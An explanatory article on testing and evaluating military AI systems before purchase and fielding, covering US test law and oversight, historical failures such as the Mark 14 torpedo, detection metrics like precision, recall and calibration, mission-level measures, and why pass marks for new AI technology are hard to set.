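# Performance metrics and functional testing for military AI systems before acquisition and deployment

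## How armed forces test a system before buying and fielding it

Military test and evaluation means collecting data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging those data against stated criteria. Armed forces test weapons, vehicles and software before buying them, and again before giving them to troops, to learn what each system can do and where it fails. Systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI) go through the same process, but the way developers build them makes them harder to test. The reasons for testing are older than computers, as the US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo shows.

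The Mark 14 was the US Navy's newest submarine torpedo when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. It was designed to run beneath a ship's armour and explode under the keel, triggered by the ship's magnetic field. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war. Torpedoes were expensive, the budget was small and the factories could not make enough of them. In exercises, crews fired torpedoes with dummy warheads and an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor. The Navy counted a success if the torpedo passed under the target ship, so one running far too deep would also have passed the test. According to *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo*, a page on the hobbyist history site WW2DB, the only prewar live shots with a magnetic exploder were two in 1926 using an earlier version, one of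 which did not explode.

In combat the torpedo ran about ten feet too deep because live warheads were heavier than the exercise ones, according to the Naval Undersea Museum. The magnetic exploder often fired early, and the contact exploder, which was meant to work when the torpedo struck a hull, was most likely to fail on a square hit. Each fault hid the next, and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance at first blamed the submarine captains. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood confirmed the depth fault in mid-1942 by having submarines fire into nets. By then crews had fired more than 800 torpedoes with little success. The Navy ordered the magnetic exploder switched off in June 1943 and fixed the contact exploder that September, 21 months after the United States entered the war, according to dates on NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. Japan had fired its own torpedoes at target ships for years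 before the war and did not have these problems.

### Kinds of test, and who runs them

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, describes three kinds of testing. Contractors and government teams carry out developmental testing while engineers are still designing and building the system, to find faults and check it against its specifications. The government runs operational testing later, on a system close to the production version. In live-fire testing, government testers examine how well a combat-ready system survives attack and how much damage it does.

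In its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, matches developmental and operational testing to what engineers call verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it does what its users need. A system can pass developmental testing and fail operational testing if the requirements were wrong, or if the people and conditions in the field differ from those the engineers expected.

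The Javelin, an anti-tank missile that soldiers carry and fire from the shoulder, is an example of such a difference. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) describes an operational test in which Army troops had to carry the missile a realistic distance before firing it. Some of the missiles then would not leave the launch tube, a fault that would not have shown up if technicians had taken the missiles straight from their crates. The cause was a badly designed wiring harness on an external pin, which the Army later redesigned.

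US law includes this kind of realism in its definition of operational testing. The statute, published on the government site GovInfo, defines it as a field test to find out whether a system works in combat for "typical military users". Contractor staff who worked on a system may not run its operational tests, and results from computer models alone do not count, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*. Each service has its own test organisation, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command.

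Functional testing is a method that can be used at any of these stages. The tester supplies an input or performs an action and checks that the system responds as it should. A developer may run thousands of functional tests overnight on a new software version, and a government tester may repeat a few of them in the field. Speed, security and ease of use need separate tests.

### What operational testers judge

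American operational testers report on four qualities, including effectiveness and suitability. In 1997, GAO reported that the Defense Department defined effectiveness as the degree to which a system accomplishes its mission when representative personnel use it in its planned environment, which includes tactics and enemy countermeasures. Suitability is the degree to which a force can use and sustain the system in the field. It covers whether the system is available when needed, reliable, easy to repair, compatible with other equipment and safe to handle.

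Survivability covers how a system fares under attack. AcqNotes' *Operational Test and Evaluation*, a guide for US defence acquisition staff, divides it into susceptibility (roughly, how easily an enemy can hit the system), vulnerability (how badly a hit damages it) and recoverability (how well it recovers afterwards). Lethality is a weapon's power to damage or destroy its target, and testers assess it only when the system is or carries a weapon. The Mark 14 torpedo would have failed on effectiveness, although its warhead was lethal enough when it exploded under a ship.

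### Why Congress created an independent office

By the early 1980s the US services had their own test organisations, which often found faults, but a service could still recommend production despite them. Conahan (1983), in *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, gave examples to the Senate committee considering a bill to create a new testing office. In 1982 the Navy's test force evaluated the F/A-18 as an attack aircraft, found its range inadequate and recommended against approving it for service. That December the Navy recommended full production anyway, saying it had fixed the problems or would fix them. The data sheet that Congress received on the aircraft left out the range limits. The Air Force had approval to produce new avionics for the B-52 bomber in July 1979 but did not begin operational testing of them until June 1980.

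Congress passed the law that same year. GAO reported in 1997 that Congress acted because the people buying the systems also oversaw the tests, the tests were inadequate, and the services fielded systems that performed poorly. The law created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. The services still run the tests, but the director approves the plans for major programmes and then reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable.

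The office's value has been disputed ever since. A Defense Department advisory panel concluded in 1993 that it imposed unnecessary oversight and demanded too much detail, and service officials told GAO that much of the extra testing was not worth the time and money. But GAO examined 13 weapon programmes and found that the office's pressure had made testing more thorough and more realistic. The Javelin march was one of the office's demands. The director cannot stop a purchase, however, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025.

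### One system from requirement to fielding

In a hypothetical example, an army wants a small drone whose camera finds vehicles. Maven, a US Defense Department project that began in 2017, does a real version of this task by picking out objects in imagery and video, according to GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*.

The work begins with a requirement that can be tested. "Find vehicles" is too vague for a drone's camera, so the army has to specify which vehicles, from what height, in what light and weather, and how many misses and false alarms it will accept. It also needs a concept of employment, which is the plan for who will use the drone, for what and how. If an operator will check every vehicle the camera marks before passing its position to the artillery, a false alarm takes a few seconds of the operator's time. If the drone steered a missile by itself, a false alarm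 could kill somebody, so the same camera would need a much stricter requirement.

A contractor then builds the drone. Its vehicle-finder is a model, a component that takes in a picture and draws boxes around the things it classes as vehicles. People draw boxes on thousands of aerial photographs, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its boxes match theirs, without a programmer writing rules for what a truck looks like. This adjustment is called training, and learning from examples labeled with the right answer is called supervised learning. A vision model can have hundreds of millions of these internal numbers, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and they generally have no plain meaning that an engineer could inspect. Testers can treat older AI that follows hand-written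 rules as ordinary software.

Besides the model, a drone system includes the lens, the airframe that shakes the lens, the onboard computer, the radio link, the screen and the operator. The contractor may have to shrink the model to fit the onboard computer, and the smaller version may not behave like the one that did well in the laboratory.

Developmental testing can start with the model alone. Developers run it on photographs that they kept out of training and count the errors. Once the drone is assembled, they add functional tests. They feed it a clip with one truck in it and check that a box appears, that the alert reaches the screen and that the position is right. They also unplug the camera and check that the operator sees a fault warning rather than an empty road. Government engineers then fly the drone over a range with vehicles parked at known spots. If it misses trucks under trees,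 the developers add pictures of trucks under trees to the training data and train again. This produces a new model, so the old results no longer fully apply.

With ordinary equipment, a tester can check a sample of conditions and infer how the equipment will perform in the ones in between. This works less well with trained models. For example, a drone that finds a truck at noon and at dusk may still miss it at four o'clock. According to the guidebook, this is because the models' outputs are hard to predict, can change with small changes in the input, and depend in complicated ways on the training data. The developers also keep changing the configuration.

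For the operational test, the army gives early production drones to soldiers from an ordinary unit and sends them on exercise against opponents who move at night and hide their vehicles in barns. The service's test agency runs the event, and the contractor's engineers do not take part. Testers judge effectiveness by whether the unit finds enemy columns in time to act, rather than by how many trucks the model detects. For suitability, they record dead batteries, broken propellers, and whether operators still check the model's marks properly after six hours. For survivability, they consider the effects of jamming and gunfire. The drone carries no weapon, so they do not assess lethality, although they could reasonably examine how the artillery uses the positions it receives.

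If the drone does well by day and badly in rain, the testers report this, and an acquisition official decides whether to buy it, field it for dry weather only, send it back for more work or cancel it. US law is stricter for major programmes. Under the provision in Counsel Stack's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, they may not go beyond low-rate initial production (small early batches) until initial operational testing has taken place. A cheap drone would be unlikely to count as a major programme, so the official would have more discretion.

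### Other kinds of AI, and the US manual

Supervised learning suits a camera because every picture has a right answer. Reinforcement learning suits tasks that require a series of choices in a changing situation. The developer sets a reward, and the model learns by trial and error which choices earn it. The drone could learn its search route this way in a simulator, scoring a point for each vehicle found. A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, summarise and answer questions. It could turn a day's sightings into a written report. Language models are one form of generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. An agent is a model with tools, memory and a control loop that pursues a goal over many steps. An agent told to find a convoy could send out the drone, read the results, send it somewhere else and draft the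 message to headquarters.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the main American rulebook for operational testing of AI, was written far more for camera-based systems than for AI agents. In force since 9 December 2024, it sets procedures for the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. These procedures are meant to let testers judge the four qualities with scientific rigour throughout a system's life, not only before purchase. They range from rules on datasets to checks on the user's ability to notice when a system misbehaves. The manual applies across the department and to every route for buying these systems, including secret programmes and special cases such as missile defence.

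Under the manual, operational testing "may include" functional tests of the model by itself, but it "must include" an evaluation of the model together with the system's other components and its users. The drone's model would therefore need this evaluation even if it scored highly on photographs.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, which the department regards as the most mature area for these procedures. It leaves out generative AI, reinforcement learning and other advanced methods, and the department promised an update once test procedures for them had matured. The exclusion is not entirely consistent, since testers must also plan for hallucinations, which the glossary defines in terms of generated content. The developmental guidebook of February 2025 also left generative AI to a later release. As of July 2026, the department had neither amended nor withdrawn the manual. Its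 official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the manual with its original date and no change number. "DoW" stands for Department of War, the name the administration has used since September 2025.

Language models and agents are still subject to operational testing. The manual's parent instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), covers the department's systems and services whatever technology they contain. But testers lack a procedure made for language models and agents, and they now need one, because agents were among the military uses of AI that GAO examined in 2026.

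### Strategic environments

How much a gap of this kind matters depends on where the system is used. A strategic environment is a setting where one error could start, widen or lose a major war, though US strategy papers use the phrase more loosely for the general state of world politics. Missile warning is one example, because software that mistakes a harmless rocket for an attack could prompt a real attack in response. Nuclear command is another, because leaders depend on it to learn what is happening and to send orders to nuclear forces, and a fault could block or garble an order. A third is crisis advice, where a language model that summarises intelligence for a head of government might overstate how close the other side is to striking.

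The drone can miss a hundred trucks on a test range with little consequence, and submarine crews eventually worked out what was wrong with the Mark 14 torpedo from hundreds of failed shots. Nobody can collect that many real cases of nuclear attack, so testers of these systems have to rely on simulations and indirect evidence.

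## Metrics, from model scores to mission results

Testers score the drone's vehicle-finder by comparing its output on each picture with the correct answer, called ground truth, which people have recorded beforehand. The usual metrics are ratios based on the counts of correct and incorrect outputs. They are simple to compute but easy to misread, because the same model can look excellent or nearly useless depending on the mix of pictures.

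### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose, for simplicity, that the model only has to raise an alarm when a picture contains a vehicle. In this hypothetical test, the testers use 10,000 pictures, half of them with a vehicle. Each picture falls into one of the four cells of a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Vehicle in the picture | No vehicle in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4,750 hits | 100 false alarms |
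| No alarm | 250 misses | 4,900 correct rejections |

Four metrics follow from the table:

- Accuracy is the share of all pictures that the model gets right: (hits + correct rejections) / all pictures = 9,650 / 10,000 = 96.5%.
- Recall is the share of real targets that it finds: hits / (hits + misses) = 4,750 / 5,000 = 95%.
- Precision is the share of its alarms that are right: hits / (hits + false alarms) = 4,750 / 4,850 = 98%.
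- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless pictures that set it off: false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) = 100 / 5,000 = 2%.

Recall and the false-alarm rate each come from a single column of the table. Precision comes from the top row, which spans both columns, so it depends on how many pictures of each kind the testers used.

In its 2024 manual on operational testing, the Department of Defense requires a programme's test strategy to include metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall" and to set out how testers will derive others to suit the mission. Accuracy is not very informative when targets are rare. In its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, the department gives the example of a model that would be 99.99999% accurate but useless, because it always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack.

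Developers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A model with 95% recall and 60% precision has an F1 score of 0.74, and so does a model with 60% recall and 95% precision. A commander who fears a surprise attack would want the first model because it finds 95% of the vehicles, while one who is short of shells would want the second because 95% of its alarms are right. The guidebook advises testers to ask users which kind of error matters more, and then check that the developers trained and scored the model accordingly.

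### Rare targets

Most pictures from a real patrol show empty fields. Suppose the drone takes 100,000 pictures and one in 500, or 200 in total, contains a vehicle. The same model still has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, so it finds 190 vehicles and misses 10, but it also raises 1,996 false alarms on the other 99,800 pictures. Its precision falls from 98% on the test pictures to 190 / 2,186, or about 9%.

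The share of pictures that contain a vehicle is the base rate. With recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

On a busy road behind the front, where perhaps one picture in 20 contains a vehicle, the formula gives a 71% chance that an alarm is right. For half the alarms to be right on the quiet patrol, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.19%. Accuracy does not show how many alarms are false. It is 98% on the patrol, higher than on the test pictures, but a camera that never raised an alarm would score 99.8%.

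Testers still have a good reason to use a half-and-half test set, because collecting 5,000 pictures of vehicles at the patrol's base rate would mean gathering and checking 2.5 million pictures. The balanced set measures recall and the false-alarm rate well if its pictures resemble those from the field, and testers can then calculate precision for whatever base rate the unit expects. Quoting the 98% without the base rate it depends on is a mistake. In missile warning, real attacks are far rarer than one case in 500.

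### Moving the alarm threshold

The model does not produce a plain yes or no. It gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, and somebody chooses the threshold above which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more vehicles and more haystacks. Three possible settings of the same hypothetical model would do this on the patrol:

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Vehicles missed, of 200 | False alarms | Precision |
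|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.1% | 60 | 100 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 2% | 10 | 1,996 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 10% | 2 | 9,980 | 2% |

Testers draw the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve by plotting recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal line, while a better model gives a curve that bows towards the top left corner, where recall is high and false alarms are few. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen picture with a vehicle gets a higher score than a randomly chosen picture without one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

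Changing the threshold is free, but it only moves the system along its curve. To get a better curve, the developers need a better model or camera. A buyer therefore learns little from a contractor's offer of 99% recall without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

The ROC curve does not reflect the base rate. When targets are rare, all the usable settings lie close to its left edge, where false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 2% look almost the same even though the second produces 20 times as many false alarms. A plot of precision against recall, which developers also use, shows the difference clearly.

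### Scoring boxes

The drone's real model draws a box around each vehicle, so testers also need a rule for when a box counts as a hit. They usually divide the area that the model's box shares with the true box by the total area the two boxes cover. This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A common rule counts 0.5 or more as a hit. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width scores exactly 0.5. For a truck only 12 pixels long in the picture, that shift is four pixels, so boxes around small vehicles easily fail the rule. A second box on the same truck counts as a false alarm.

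This kind of scoring has no correct rejections, because nobody can count the boxes that the model rightly did not draw. It therefore has no false-alarm rate in the sense above, and testers instead report false alarms per picture, per hour or per square kilometre. They also plot precision against recall for each kind of vehicle, and the area under that curve is the average precision. The mean over all kinds of vehicle, called the mean average precision, is the usual headline score for a detector. It is useful for comparing two models on the same pictures, but it averages over every threshold, so it does not show how well a model performs at the single threshold the drone will use in flight.

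### Confidence

Operators may see the model's score as a percentage beside the box and read it as the chance that the box is right. This is safe only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model marks boxes with 90% confidence, nine in ten of them contain a vehicle.

One common measure is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the boxes into groups by confidence and, for each group, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of boxes that were correct. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose 600 boxes have an average confidence of 90% and 80% of them are correct, while 400 have an average confidence of 60% and 55% are correct. The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

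An experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets did much worse, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior officer for intelligence and surveillance (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021). Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" and that its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. His figures are round numbers from a talk, and the article gives neither the number of images nor the definition of a right answer, so they are more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement.

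Testers who checked calibration only at the slanting angle could easily have missed the fault. A change in the base rate can also ruin calibration, even if the vehicles look the same. If a box is 90% likely to be right when half the pictures contain vehicles, the evidence in the picture favours a vehicle by nine to one. On the patrol, the odds against a vehicle are 499 to one before anyone looks, so the same box is less than 2% likely to be right.

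### From the model to the mission

Recall, precision and calibration are measures of performance, which quantify how well a system does a technical task. Measures of effectiveness quantify how much the system helps a mission succeed, such as the share of enemy columns that the drone's unit finds in time.

Michael Gilmore, then the US Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), told the services' test agencies that confusing technical performance with mission success was unacceptable. DOT&E's *Reporting of Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) Results* (2010) points out that testers who do so may miss that a system with good technical numbers fails in combat with a typical crew. They may also condemn a system that falls short on some number but still makes missions succeed more often.

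The Navy's P-8A Poseidon, a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines, later showed how far formal requirements and mission performance can diverge, although its problems had nothing to do with AI. The Department of Defense's *P-8A December 31, 2012 SAR* (2013) described the programme as "on track to meet all Key Performance Parameters", its most important formal requirements. After operational testing from September 2012 to March 2013, Gilmore concluded that the aircraft was not effective for surveillance or for searching wide areas for submarines, Australian Aviation reported. In January 2014 the commander of the Pacific Fleet flew in one and said that in his opinion it was exceeding its key performance parameters "by a wide margin", according to *Top Weapons Buyer Disputes P-8 Testing Woes* (2014). He and Gilmore could both have been right, since an aircraft can meet every key performance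 parameter and still be ineffective if the parameters leave out something the mission needs.

A glossary from the National Academies allows testers to build a measure of effectiveness out of several measures of performance. One way is to multiply success rates along a chain of steps. For the drone, with hypothetical numbers, the chain might be:

| Step | Success rate when all earlier steps have succeeded |
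|---|---|
| The drone is over the right road while the column is on it | 0.90 |
| The model marks the column | 0.90 |
| The operator confirms the mark | 0.95 |
| The position reaches the artillery in time | 0.85 |

The unit succeeds in about 65% of cases (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85), even though each step succeeds at least 85% of the time. A perfect model would raise the overall rate to only 73%.

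Rice (2022) models the American "kill chain" (find, fix, track, target, engage) as a product of this kind and takes the partial derivative with respect to each input, which shows how much improving that input would raise the total. In a plain product, the derivative for a step is the total divided by that step's own rate, so a small gain raises the total most at the weakest step. One extra percentage point on the radio link would add 0.77 of a point to the drone unit's success rate, against 0.73 for the model and 0.69 for the operator. *Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains* treats each step as either succeeding or failing, and offers ways to calculate how uncertain the total is from the uncertainty about each rate.

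The multiplication only works if testers measure each rate on the cases that got through the earlier steps. An operator who confirms 95% of clear marks in a classroom may confirm fewer of the blurred ones that a model produces in the field. For the same reason, a better model can fail to improve the mission result. Suppose a new version finds 99% of columns instead of 90% but raises more false alarms, which distract the operator, who now confirms 86% of the true marks instead of 95%. The product is 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.86 × 0.85, which is 0.65 again. The result would also stay the same if the artillery could only engage ten targets a day and the old model already found thirty.

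A model with a poor score per picture might still serve the unit well, because the drone photographs the same truck many times as it flies past. At 60% recall, five independent pictures would find the truck 99% of the time. But the pictures are rarely independent, because a truck under a tree in one is usually under the tree in the next.

### Time, reliability and workload

DOT&E's *Quantitative Mission-focused Measures* advises testers to pick a small number of mission measures, such as the rate of successful hits, and to support them with measures for the separate steps. It also advises them to prefer continuous measures to pass-or-fail ones. Two drones that each find nine columns out of ten tie on a pass-or-fail count, even if one finds them at eight kilometres and the other at two. Measuring the distance or the time shows the difference and usually takes fewer trials.

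Speed can be misleading if testers don't also measure correctness. In DASH-2, a US Air Force experiment in planning strikes on a given set of targets, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. The AI tools were about 400 times as fast per plan, but not all of their plans would have worked. If an officer needed two minutes to check each one, checking all ten would take longer than the staff took to write three. The time until the commander has a workable plan would be a fairer measure.

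Reports from real operations often count output in the same way. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, a language model, within the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an earlier Army demonstration in which 20 people with Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. These are large savings in time and staff, but neither figure measures how many of the targets were correct or whether striking them contributed to any military success.

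Reliability is the probability that a system does its job under stated conditions for a stated time. Engineers traditionally calculate it from the average time between failures. If a drone's hardware breaks down at a constant average rate of once every 50 flying hours, the drone will complete a six-hour flight with probability e^(−6/50), or 89%. According to the guidebook, however, software does not wear out, and a model's errors do not follow this pattern. A model that cannot detect trucks under trees will fail every time the drone crosses a wood but may never fail over a desert, so its hourly failure rate would mostly reflect where the testers flew.

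Workload has two meanings in US guidance. In the 2024 manual it is the amount of work the system can handle. In DOT&E's guidance on measures it is the burden on the operator, which testers can measure by survey, ideally asking operators the same questions by day and by night, alongside objective measures such as their error rate. Testers can also estimate part of this burden from the false-alarm rate. If the drone takes one picture a second, a false-alarm rate of 2% means about 72 false alarms an hour, which take up 12 minutes of the operator's time at ten seconds each. With the threshold at 0.2 there would be 360 an hour, and checking them would take the operator the whole hour. The system would therefore not achieve its 99% recall at that setting in practice, even if operators kept trusting the alarms.

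### What an error costs

Recall and precision don't reflect how much each error matters, but testers can weight the errors. Suppose an operator checks every alarm, and the army judges a missed vehicle to be 100 times as bad as a wasted check. Over the patrol, the 0.9 threshold leads to 60 missed vehicles and 100 wasted checks, for a weighted error total of 60 × 100 + 100 = 6,100. The total is about 3,000 at the 0.5 threshold and about 10,200 at 0.2, so the army should choose 0.5.

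Now suppose the same model steers a missile by itself, and the army judges a strike on something harmless to be 100 times as bad as a missed vehicle. The 0.9 threshold does the least harm of the three settings, about 10,000 units. Not using the missile does only 200 units of harm, one for each missed vehicle, so the model is far worse than nothing as a weapon's only guide, even though it is worth having as an operator's aid.

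If the model's confidence is well calibrated for the place where it operates, the best threshold is the harm from a false alarm divided by the combined harm from a false alarm and a missed target. The system should act when the probability of a target exceeds this threshold, which is about 1% for the drone with an operator and 99% for the missile.

The weights are hard to justify because no test can measure how many missed trucks equal one wrecked ambulance, and many people would refuse to name a number. A single weight for all false alarms is also too crude, since the confusion matrix counts an alarm over a haystack the same as one over a school bus. An army can instead set a limit on the worse error and then look for the highest recall within it. This fits the guidebook's view that some levels of precision or recall are unacceptable, whatever the other figure is. Either way, the commanders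 and officials who answer for the results should choose the weights or the limit, rather than the engineer who sets the threshold.

### Official advice, and what averages hide

The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has published four frameworks for testing AI, which cover the model, its integration into a system, its human users and its operational use. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* tells programmes to ask whether their metrics are relevant "to both the task and operational context". According to the guidebook's summary of the frameworks, testers should choose metrics and criteria for each step of joining the model to the rest of the system, because parts that work alone can behave unexpectedly together.

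The guidebook adds that developers should disclose which metric they used to train the model, and that programme officials and subject experts should check that it suits the mission. It warns that using the wrong metric can do more harm than using none. This procedural advice is sound, but the guidebook does not supply the metrics. It describes metrics for AI models, and for the systems that contain them, as areas of active research.

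In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) propose a score that reflects how carefully a team built its system. Both work at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that supports the department's developmental test office. Their checklists cover, for example, whether end users helped to write the detailed requirements and whether the programme has a procedure for replacing the model. The answers help testers decide what to examine. If nobody has defined the hardware's limits, for instance, they should test it until it fails. A carefully built drone can still miss trucks, so the score does not measure how well a system performs.

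A common objection to all these metrics is that an average can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose the test pictures contain 980 trucks and 20 missile launchers, and the model finds 95% of the trucks but only four of the launchers. Recall is 93.5% over all the vehicles, or 57.5% if the testers calculate it for each type and average the two, and neither figure shows that the model misses four out of five launchers. The guidebook accepts both methods, and a contractor would prefer to quote the higher figure.

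Averages of distance have the same weakness. If the drone reports nine positions that are 10 metres off and one that is 510 metres off, the mean error is 60 metres, the same as if all ten were 60 metres off. Squaring the errors, averaging them and taking the square root gives 162 metres for the first set and 60 for the second. This method gives more weight to the large error, but only the full list shows that one position in ten is 510 metres off, which could put a shell in the next village.

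The guidebook largely accepts the objection. It calls for separate figures for average and worst-case performance, because a trained model's errors can be both extreme and hard to predict. Testers have to search deliberately for the worst cases, using the result of each test to choose the next. Developers can also train a model to do better in its worst cases, though this usually lowers its average performance somewhat.

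A tester who searches long enough can probably find a picture on which any given vision model fails, so the worst case over all possible pictures hardly separates good models from bad ones. A more useful report would give recall for each condition the unit expects to meet, list the failures the search found, and estimate how often each would occur in use. The estimate is the hardest part because it depends on where the army sends the drone and what the enemy does there.

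## Why pass marks for a new technology are hard to set

A pass mark is the value a metric must reach before the buyer accepts a system. US requirements usually give a minimum value, called the threshold, and a desired value, called the objective. The army in the drone example could choose its pass marks because it knew what the drone was for and could roughly estimate how bad each kind of error would be. Buyers of a new technology often know neither, so they may be able to name a quality they want but not say how much of it is enough.

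A testable requirement states a task, the conditions, a measure and a value. The Department of Defense's developmental guidebook adds that the test has to be affordable, which is harder with trained models because they can be so sensitive to small changes that a single requirement needs a great many tests.

### A call for a space-threat tool

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the US Defense Department's office for buying commercial technology, invited proposals for its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, due by 24 September 2026. The software would track missile threats and threats in space by combining radar, satellite images, video and intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture. DIU gives numbers for some of the qualities it wants but not for others.

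| Quality | What DIU specifies |
|---|---|
| Delay from data arriving to data on screen | 5 seconds, with an objective of 2 |
| Volume of data | About 20–30 megabytes a minute, with bursts up to about 5 gigabytes a minute |
| Publicly catalogued security flaws | Zero rated critical or high |
| Telling apart objects that are close together, when data are poor | "High-confidence notifications"; no number |
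| Time to detect, classify and attribute an event | An improvement; no number |
| Accuracy compared with existing systems | "Significant" improvement, as an advantage in a bid; no number |
| Explaining its conclusions | "Transparent reasoning"; no number |

The numbers cover only how the software handles data, not whether its conclusions are right. A tool that took 1.9 seconds to mark the wrong satellite as a threat could still meet them all.

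Even the five-second latency figure is incomplete. It counts time from when data reach the software, so it excludes any delay at the sensor, and DIU does not say whether it is an average or a limit for every item. A tester could settle those points quickly. Testing "high-confidence" would be harder, because someone would have to decide how close together the objects are, how poor the data are, what share of notifications must be right and how many false alarms a week the operators will tolerate.

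DIU has reasons for leaving the pass marks open. It is looking for a prototype, wants vendors to attach confidence scores to their outputs, and can still write pass marks into the prototype contract. But a prototype that the government judges successful can lead to a production contract without another competition, so someone must define success before then. DIU lists the ability to validate a model against representative operational cases as an advantage in a bid, not as a requirement.

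### When the use is still changing

DIU wants alerts that work whether an analyst checks each one, a person supervises and can step in, or the process is fully automated. It has not chosen among these arrangements, and each needs its own limit on false alarms, as with the drone's camera.

American missile defence went through a larger change of this kind. *Technological Controversy and US Ballistic Missile Defence* (Spinardi, 2009) begins with Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors that the United States announced in 1967 to defend against a small Chinese attack. Ten of its fifteen planned areas were major cities. In 1969 the Nixon administration reassigned the same design to protect American missile silos and renamed it Safeguard. Suppose such a system stopped 80 of 100 incoming warheads. The 20 that got through could kill millions of people in cities, but would leave most of a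 large field of silos intact. A result that would fail the system as a defence of cities might therefore well pass it as a defence of silos.

Changes to a system that uses trained models often change the plan for using it. According to the guidebook, each redesign of a model can be expected to affect how operators can best use it, so the concept of employment may go through as many versions as the software.

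### When there is nothing to compare it with

An army buying a truck can base its requirements on how its old truck performs. When only people have done a task before, the only available comparison is with people, but the guidebook warns against requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans". Suppose a team of analysts finds 80% of vehicles on average, its best member finds 92%, and the whole team falls to 65% at the end of a night shift. A model that finds 85% is better than the team's average and much better than its night-shift result, but worse than its best member. The model will not get tired, but it may fail after a slight change of background that no analyst would notice. DIU's comparison with "existing baseline systems" is similarly unclear, because DIU does not name those systems or give their scores.

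Some qualities have no earlier measurements. The department's ethical principles require AI to be traceable and governable, among other things, but the guidebook says metrics for the principles "are not well established". US policy on autonomous weapons also requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and testers have to turn that requirement into something they can check. They could measure how quickly an operator notices a bad target and cancels the attack, which would show whether the operator had time to use judgment but not whether the judgment was sound.

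### When the easy measure takes over

A measure like this can gradually replace the quality it was supposed to represent, especially if it produces a clear number. American missile defence interceptors, for example, have to collide with a warhead in space, and collisions in flight tests are easy to count. The interceptors also have to tell the warhead apart from decoys, which is harder to test and at least as important against a capable enemy.

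*Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) quotes testimony given to Congress in 2000 by Philip Coyle, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing. Coyle said that the large balloon used in the tests looked so unlike the warhead in infrared that the interceptor could easily tell them apart. The general in charge of the programme openly said that the tests were meant to show that a collision was possible, not to challenge the interceptor's ability to discriminate. Counting hits was reasonable for that purpose, but a legislator would have been wrong to read the hit rate as the chance of stopping a real attack.

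### When the product changes and the seller knows more

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, contrasts AI with hardware whose main performance requirements stay largely fixed after the design stage. An AI model's performance can change significantly with every update. Suppose the drone's contract requires at least 90% recall and at most 2% false alarms. A new version with 99% recall and 2.1% false alarms would fail, although many commanders would prefer it. The National Academies warn that narrow requirements could lead the services to discard systems that tested better than expected. The guidebook recommends measuring performance more fully, so that officials can accept a shortfall on one requirement in return for a surplus on another.

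DIU favours vendors that can retrain and redeploy their models automatically during operations, so the version that passes the prototype test may not be the one in service a month later. Agents that remember earlier tasks can also change their behaviour during use, even without an update.

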